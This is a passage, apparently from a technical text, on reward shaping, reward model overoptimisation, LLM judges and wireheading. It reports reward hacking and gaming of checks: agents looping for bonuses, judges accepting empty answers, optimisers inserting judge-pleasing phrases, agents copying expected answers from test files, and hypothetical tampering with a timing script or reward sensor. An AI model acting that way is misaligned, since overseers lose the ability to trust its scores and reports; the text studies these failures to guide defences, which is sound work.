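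The games are short, with 15 items in the auction and at most 10 rounds of negotiation. For longer tasks, Yang and colleagues used ScienceWorld, a simulated environment where an agent carries out science tasks. SelfGoal raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 10.7 to 15.1 on the longest tasks, from 26.7 to 31.5 on medium ones and from 29.6 to 31.0 on short ones. Subgoals therefore helped more on the long and medium tasks, which need more planning, but the long tasks remained by far the hardest. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help with planning.

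None of these experiments tested whether the individual subgoals were good. The model judges which subgoals are useful, and SelfGoal never checks whether the model has reached one. Subgoals that stop being useful usually stay in the tree, although the model can ignore them. When Yang and colleagues deleted subgoals the model had not picked for more than five rounds, performance hardly changed. Some subgoals also conflicted with the root goal. In the negotiation, Alice's goal was to minimise the gap between her profit and her partner's, regardless of her own profit, yet the first branch of her tree was to maximise the number of items she received. SelfGoal did well despite such branches, and we can't tell from the overall scores which subgoals were responsible.

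### Paying an agent for progress

SelfGoal puts subgoals into a prompt. Engineers also often use subgoals in training, by rewarding agents for reaching them. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never happen to earn that reward, so reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way to guide it. Process reward models serve a similar purpose by scoring the individual steps of a language model's reasoning.

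These extra rewards can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose an agent starts 10 steps from a goal that is worth 10, and its designer adds a reward of 1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns 9.6 for the steps and 9.1 for the goal, or 18.7 in total. Now suppose the agent steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever. Every second step earns 1, so the total is

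1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) = 50.3.

The agent can do better still by walking most of the way first, but the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) reports that agents fell about 500 times on average before they learned to balance. To help with the second task, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it received a reward when riding towards the goal and no penalty when riding away.

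In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much damage such a bonus can do. They trained agents to cross a small grid with a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. The agents could see only the squares near them. In 20 runs with a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, no agent learned the task. They calculate that going back and forth between two squares would earn about 2 in discounted bonuses, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

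### Potential-based shaping

The obvious remedy is to charge the agent for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 exactly how to do this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, usually higher for states that seem closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) restates the theorem that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with potential-based extra reward is also optimal without it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar add that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the environment and its rewards.

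The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so does every later pair. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, provided that Φ is zero in terminal states and bounded in all others. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

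In the example above, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The agent now earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 for the first step forward and loses 0.90 for the step back. One lap is still worth about 0.20 after discounting, but an endless series of laps adds up to exactly 10. The extra rewards for walking straight to the goal also add up to 10, and the agent then receives the 9.1 for reaching it. Its total is 19.1 for walking to the goal and 10 for looping, so looping is no longer the better strategy.

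Engineers can use the same method to reward subgoals in a particular order. An agent's current position may not show which subgoals it has already reached, so *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the history of states and argues that the guarantee still holds. The agent can still skip a subgoal if it finds a better route. Forcing it to pass through every subgoal can rule out the best policy because, as *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) points out, the subgoals may not lie on the best path.

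The theorem is about the best policy, however, which an agent may not find. In their grids, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. In the grids with lava, the shortest-path potential made agents learn faster than without shaping, but the straight-line potential had no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including in the lava, and it was negative everywhere else. An agent halfway to the goal therefore earned about 0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is still a bad policy overall because the agent misses the reward for reaching the goal, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of that reward.

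The guarantee also becomes harder to keep when an agent revises its subgoals. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical result assumes a potential that stays fixed during training. The terms cancel only if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering. Suppose the website agent enters a state while its potential is 5, then decides that its current subgoal matters less and lowers the potential to 2. If it loses only 2 on leaving, it keeps a reward of 3 just for revising the subgoal. Subtracting the old potential instead can prevent this, but someone other than the agent should probably keep track of it.

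Potential-based shaping has a more basic limit with open-ended targets, because it preserves which policies are best under a reward that already exists. The website's owner could supply such a reward by rewarding the agent for each returning user, and then add shaping rewards for faster loading without changing which policy is best. The agent's objective would still be the number of returning users, with any flaws that number has as a measure of a good website. For a target like "make this software library more useful", no such reward exists. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy receives a total of −Φ(s₀), whether it improves the library or deletes it. The theorem still holds, because every policy was equally good before shaping too. If the designer instead rewards subgoals in a way that doesn't cancel out, those rewards become the agent's whole objective.

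### Subgoals pursued for their own sake

An agent might keep pursuing a subgoal after that subgoal has stopped helping with the larger goal. For example, the website agent might keep increasing the number of profiles after finding that they don't bring anyone back. People do something similar when they save money for a purpose and keep saving long after they have enough.

Standard reinforcement learning theory gives a reason to expect agents to correct this. An agent values an intermediate state for the rewards it expects to follow. In her article about the bicycle, Randløv gives the example of an agent that controls a factory machine. The agent is indifferent to the temperature itself but has learned that very high temperatures lead to a penalty. If the penalty disappeared, further experience would teach the agent to stop cooling the machine.

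Wiewiora shows that the same is true of subgoals rewarded through a potential. He studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward for each action in each state. Given the same experience, an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with each state's potential, Φ(s), added to its Q-values. For almost all the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. A potential therefore works like a first guess about which states are valuable, which the agent can correct by learning, rather than a lasting reward for the subgoal.

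This correction requires the agent to keep learning and to encounter situations in which the subgoal doesn't help. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. If it trains in mazes with many chests and few keys, picking up every key is a good policy. In a maze with ten keys and two chests, the same policy wastes time on eight useless keys. If training has ended, the agent will keep following that policy, as though it valued the keys themselves.

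The best-known examples of trained agents don't show whether this happens, because their designers rewarded the intermediate behaviour directly. The bicycle agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal. A soccer-playing robot mentioned in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) was rewarded for touching the ball, and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The boat-racing agent described earlier was collecting points that the game awarded. These agents maximised the reward they were given, and their designers had confused a means with an end. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

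One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results is harder to explain this way. When agents could see only a 5 × 5 area, some of those trained with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned to cross the grid with a wall, although looping was not the best policy under their reward. The researchers suspected that the cause was a small bonus this potential adds on every step, even when the agent stands still. They shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty, but some agents still got stuck, so the loops had some other cause, at least in part. The loops are evidence that an agent can settle into useless behaviour that its reward doesn't favour, but not that it had come to value a subgoal, since an agent with a narrow view may just fail to find the gap in the wall.

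Language agents can also follow a bad subgoal even when they aren't rewarded for it, because a subgoal in the prompt influences the model's next action as long as it stays there. To tell whether an agent is pursuing a subgoal for its own sake, researchers would have to make the subgoal useless partway through a task, give the agent clear evidence of this, and see whether it stops pursuing the subgoal.

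## Learned evaluators and optimisation against them

No formula can score a target like "make this software library more useful", but a maintainer who reads two versions of the manual can usually say which is clearer. Engineers can train a reward model on many such judgements or use an LLM judge. Both can grade summaries, advice and code reviews, which ordinary programs cannot. Both also make mistakes, and an agent that works to raise its score tends to find them, even when the evaluator is a separate model that the agent cannot alter.

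### Reward models

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to mark each one out of ten, so the training data for a reward model usually consists of comparisons. The model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

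Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Engineers typically start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, they adjust the model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that this objective constrains only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two versions of a manual, but its score doesn't show whether either is good enough to publish. An agent that uses a reward model to decide whether it has reached a goal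 needs a threshold that is set separately.

An outcome reward model gives a whole answer one score. A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it, so it can locate an error at step four of a ten-step solution. A process reward model needs a label for every step, and two kinds are common. One records whether the step is correct. The other estimates the step's value by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often it gets the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the value is 0.75. The two labels can differ, because a step may be correct but bring the solution no closer.

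According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models are often better at choosing among several attempts at a problem with many steps, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes work better there. Process rewards are noisier, possibly because there are too few labelled steps, and this noise can lead to severe reward hacking. Each scored step gives an agent another chance to earn reward without finishing the task, as when the bicycle agent learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards the goal.

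### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge needs no separate training. Its prompt contains the task, the work to grade and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria. People can write the rubric, or a model can draft one for each task. The judge usually writes comments and then a score.

The Qwen team used such a judge to train *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model that predicts how a terminal, website or phone would respond to an agent's action. Details such as timestamps vary, so a prediction can be good without matching the real response exactly. The judge therefore rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward is five times the mean of these ratings. The team also tried two simpler tasks for the judge. The model learned slowly when the judge had to pick which of two predictions was closer to the real response. It hardly learned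 at all when the judge had to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

LLM judges are useful even when the correct answer is known, because it can be written in many ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule-based program was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94% of the time on a benchmark that tests whether a grader can match answers to a reference.

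A rubric makes the standard easier to inspect, but it can leave out something important. If the rubric for a manual covers clarity and completeness but not accuracy, a manual that is clear and complete but inaccurate will score well.

### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality of an answer, X, plus an independent error, Z, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent writes 100 answers and submits the one with the highest score. The winning score averages about 3.5, but the winner's true quality averages about 1.8. Errors average zero across all the answers, but choosing the highest score favours answers with positive errors.

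Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When X and Z both have mean 0, the expected true quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When true quality and error have equal variances, on average half of a high score is error. The agent is still better off choosing from 1,000 answers than from 100, because true quality rises half as fast as the score. This kind of noise makes the agent overestimate its work but never makes further selection harmful.

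Quality falls only if the evaluator's errors grow as the agent moves towards unusual answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. The agent then writes answers longer than any in that data, and its score keeps rising after extra length stops helping. In a milder version, length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding raises the score without improving quality.

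### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues tested how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. Having people grade every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

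They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. To measure how far each method had moved the policy from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and original policies give to answer y. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

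best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the evaluator's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

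True quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β times that distance.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than fitted, the peak is at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

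| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

An agent that drew 60,000 samples would do slightly worse than one that drew 100, while using 600 times the compute. The loss is small because best-of-n moves the policy so slowly. The agent would need about 200 billion samples to bring quality back down to its starting level, at d = 5. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way. With α = 0.51 and β = 0.17, quality peaks at almost the same level, 1.26, but at a KL divergence of 55, and further training can move the policy well past that point.

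In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at about the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. Stopping at the peak would prevent the decline, but finding the peak requires some measurement of true quality, which the reward model was supposed to replace.

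One question from the experiment was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions don't follow the average trend. The pothole's score also shows a limit of the experiment's design, since most people would surely prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself a reward model, and the curves measure only how the proxy departs from it, not any errors the gold model makes.

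### What later studies added

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by GPT-4's judgments and shows that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse, so length is only one of the errors that such training exploits.

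Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy with KL divergence K that has learned from M comparisons can improve on the original policy by at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even someone who knew exactly which was best could gain only as much as the best of 2pM random draws exceeds the average, and that grows very slowly. Once K exceeds about log(pM), moving further from the original policy adds risk without raising this ceiling.

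Aouad and colleagues tested the rule that peak quality grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root. If the square-root curve holds beyond the tested range, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. If quality grows with log M instead, it would take 150 million. The rule has not yet been tested with human preferences or by training a policy.

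### Judges that accept empty answers

LLM judges can fail on much simpler inputs than those a policy would find through long optimisation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their language model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", in fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these answers as correct.

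They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", on five sets of reasoning questions. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and the empty response, and had to classify the response as matching the answer or not. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the empty responses 67% of the time on average and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct 81%. GPT-4o averaged 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%, but each did far worse on some combinations of response and question set. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58% of the problems in one mathematics set. All of these judges have since been superseded, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest ones.

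Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the weakness. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These tests use the kind of answers that models normally write, so they can miss failures on the unusual text that a policy may produce in training. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks may not match its usefulness in selection or reinforcement learning.

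Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with few false acceptances, while the largest models accepted more empty answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the largest model's average false-acceptance rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the largest model's rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

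### Tuning a judge to agree with people

Engineers can also tune a judge's instructions until it agrees with human graders. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops that improved the prompts of judges and agents. One judge rated code directories from 1 to 5. A second model analysed its mistakes and rewrote its instructions, and the system kept the version that scored best. On the 15 directories used for tuning, the judge gave exactly the same rating as senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched the reference rating only 51.9% of the time.

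Those figures imply 12 matches among the 15 tuning directories (80%) and 16 among the other 39 (41%). Some of this gap comes from the labels, because engineers rated only the 15, and the rest were labelled by a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. Still, anyone who had seen only the tuning result would have expected much better agreement than the judge achieved.

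Rewriting the rubric did not help. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened definitions, capped the scores for known defects and added verification steps, and agreement on the full set of 54 directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. With the rubric unchanged, agreement then rose to 51.9%, or five more directories, when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. A judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards. But reasoning first does not help every judge, since it made some of those that Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested accept more empty answers.

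In another loop, an optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt while a judge checked the agent's explanations of problems in contracts and policies. The optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with the same paragraph, full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems. As in the collapsed training run, the optimiser needed only the judge's verdicts, not its instructions.

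### How far the remedies go

Adversarial training gives a judge examples of the kinds of responses it wrongly accepts, labelled as wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the whole set. It accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and its agreement with human graders remained high. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone reduced the starting model's acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The fragments mattered most in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test responses were not in the training data, but they were of the same general kind as the fragments. A policy in training may find other kinds, such as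 phrases that sound like a careful final check.

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. In the earlier example with 100 answers, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.3, close to the 2.5 that a perfect evaluator would achieve. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance were common to all five, the winner's true quality would reach only 2.0, and adding more models would hardly help. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

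Rubrics split one vague verdict into narrower ones, which helped the Qwen team get stable training. But the policy still learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded by having the judge apply exact matching wherever only one output could be correct, so that such phrases couldn't raise the score in those cases. They also gave the judge only the final prediction, without the model's reasoning.

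Their other defence was to base part of the reward on a program's output. Some training examples came with code that could check the prediction, giving 0 or 25 points, and the team combined the judge's score and the program's at a ratio of 9 to 1. They report that this reduces reward hacking. But if the ratio describes a weighted average, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while raising all five of the judge's ratings by one point adds 4.5. Flattery that raised the ratings that much would increase the reward even if it made the prediction fail the check.

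A rule that can veto a change avoids this trade-off. In Wahi's later system, an LLM reviewer can reject a proposed change to a prompt but cannot approve one that fails a mechanical check. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including three that told the agent to read files or run commands. Six of the 13 were reversals after the measured pass rate fell, so they relied partly on judges' scores. Rules also cover only what someone can specify, so they can check that a prompt still produces the required format but not that it gives sensible legal advice.

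Engineers can also retrain the evaluator as the agent changes, using new human comparisons of its latest answers. The reward model then learns about the long or strange answers the agent has begun to write. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the agent covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final score increases by βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example above, two stages would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.26 to 2.13. This is an extrapolation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. With α unchanged, retraining would not remove the ordinary noise that makes a winner look better than it is.

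### What the judge never sees

All these remedies try to make better use of the evidence that reaches the evaluator. Let q be the true quality of some work, e the evidence the judge sees, and r(e) the judge's score. The judge's average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(r(e) − q)²] = E[(r(e) − E[q|e])²] + E[Var(q|e)].

The first part of the judge's error is the gap between its score and the best estimate anyone could make from the same evidence. Better models, more training data and better instructions can shrink this gap. The second part is the variation in quality among pieces of work that look identical to the judge, which remains even if the judge makes that best estimate.

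The empty answers belong to the first part, since every judge had the correct answer in its prompt. A case in which Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error also belongs there. The judge had read the code and praised the error handling as defensive.

Suppose a judge sees only the library agent's log, which says that loading time fell from nine seconds to four. If 90 in 100 such logs reflect a real improvement, the best possible judge gives each one a 90% chance of being real. An agent trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to produce the same log by timing a file already in memory, until only 30 in 100 are real. Retraining the judge would correct its estimate to 30%, but the honest logs would get the same estimate because nothing in the log distinguishes them. To tell them apart, the judge would have to see the timing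 script or a measurement from someone else's laptop. Human evaluators have the same problem. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

Some of Wahi's agents found a similar gap. They could read files on the test computer, and they copied the expected answers from one of them. They passed all 47 cases in a set of contract problems, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. No judge reading only the answers could have caught them, because a copied answer is identical to an honest correct one. A faulty test case exposed them. Its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce, so an agent that gave that answer must have seen the key. Wahi now includes such impossible cases on purpose.

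## When the agent controls its own score

The library agent could get an excellent result without changing the library. Suppose the maintainers give it a script that loads a sample file and prints how long this took. The agent could change the last line so that the script always prints 0.1 seconds, however long loading takes. This is wireheading, the form of reward hacking in which an agent controls the process that produces its score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food.

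### Wireheading, gaming and overconfidence

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. An agent games a reward when it exploits a flaw in what the reward measures. The library agent would do this if it stored a ready-made copy of the sample file inside the library, so that this file loaded instantly and all others as slowly as before. The script would still work as the maintainers wrote it. An agent tampers when it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the script's last line. The maintainers could stop the gaming by timing a different file each time, but a better script wouldn't stop the tampering, because the agent could edit that script too.

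Some writers use "wireheading" only for rewriting the code of the reward function. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the word this way and lists two other kinds of tampering: influencing the people who train a learned reward model, and manipulating the inputs to the reward function. Swapping the sample file for a tiny one would be tampering with inputs. All three count as wireheading in the broader sense, because in each the agent controls part of the process that produces its score.

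In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter write the reward that the agent observes as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward before any interference and d describes how the interference changes it. Normally, d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent makes its reward sensor always report 1, then d(ř) = 1 for every ř, and the observed reward no longer carries any information about the world.

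Overconfidence can also inflate an agent's grades, without any tampering. An agent may give its new manual nine out of ten when careful readers would give it six, because it is a poor judge of manuals. A researcher can distinguish overconfidence from wireheading by changing only what the grade is used for. If the agent gives higher grades when it benefits from them, the increase is wireheading. The agent doesn't have to intend this, since training can favour high grades even if the model doesn't represent why it gives them.

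### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a device called the delusion box, through which all of an agent's observations of the world pass. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The initial program leaves the observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever the agent chooses. The box stands for any way a real agent could change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

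They ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1, would program it to output a reward of 1 forever. The agent may not be certain that the box exists, so let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if honest work earns the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

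P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that averages 0.6 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists, while one that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the agent can check the goal only through its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets credit once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the credit halves with every step of delay. If three observations would satisfy the goal but actually reaching it takes ten steps, the agent prefers the box as soon as P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%. An autotelic agent whose goal-achievement function reads a camera image has the same problem, because a picture of the block on its target would satisfy the function as well as the block itself would.

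An agent that tries to predict its inputs would also use the box, because it can program the box to produce an endless, perfectly predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows what its own program will output and so learns nothing about the world. This result is encouraging for agents that choose goals by what they might learn, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to speed up the library once it understood why loading was slow. The argument also covers only worlds that follow deterministic programs, so it doesn't show how such an agent would respond to a television showing random static.

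An agent that has programmed the box for maximum reward can gain nothing more from the world, but it could still lose that reward. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code. They argue that a reinforcement learning agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the milder claim that an agent won't be inclined to stop once it has found an easy way to get high reward.

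These arguments concern ideal agents and assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as they require. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. He proposes computing the agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. A library agent built this way would gain nothing by printing 0.1 seconds, because its model would still contain users who wait nine seconds.

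The remedy needs an accurate model of the world, as Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

### The dominance argument

Africa and Ting give a short proof that wireheading, in which an agent sets its own score, earns more reward than honest work under three assumptions. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what the agent observes, not on the true state of the world. An action is honest if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the world. The proof assumes that the agent can take a score-setting action in every state, that this action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and that honest actions yield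 at most r < 1 on average.

An agent that sets its own score at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. No policy can do better, because no step can pay more than 1. Now suppose that the agent does one step of honest work and then sets its own score forever. It receives at most r for the honest step and γ/(1 − γ) for everything afterwards. The advantage of setting the score straight away is therefore at least

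1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, an agent that sets its own score at every step receives a discounted total of 10. If it takes one honest step first, it receives at most 9.8, and if it always works honestly, it receives at most 8. Taking one honest step first therefore lowers the total by at least 1 − r, or 0.2. This minimum loss doesn't depend on γ, so making the agent more or less patient won't remove it.

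Self-grading is the simplest example. A model writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward, so it can always award itself 1. A good answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1. This is a reason to expect grades to rise, but not to expect the answers to get better or worse.

### Where the premises can fail

An agent may be able to set its own score only in certain places. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid with one special tile where an agent can replace its reward signal with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶. Suppose that an agent earns a reward of r per step elsewhere, discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step, and has to give up all reward for k steps to reach such a tile. If the tile gives 1 per step, the trip is worthwhile only when γᵏ > r. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.8, that means a trip of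 at most 22 steps. If the tile gave 10¹⁶ per step, a trip of nearly 3,700 steps would be worthwhile. Capping the reward therefore considerably weakens the incentive to reach the tile.

The action also has to stay available. Suppose that at each step someone notices the tampering with probability p and cuts off all further reward. The agent's expected total from tampering is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With the same values of γ and r, honest work is better once p exceeds about 0.25%. But if getting caught only means going back to honest work, the agent still gains by tampering for as long as it can.

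Tampering can benefit the agent even if it yields less than the full score of 1. If it yields m, the same derivation gives an advantage of m − r, so the agent gains from tampering only when m is greater than r. An agent that can persuade a judge but not control it should expect a score below 1, because persuasion sometimes fails.

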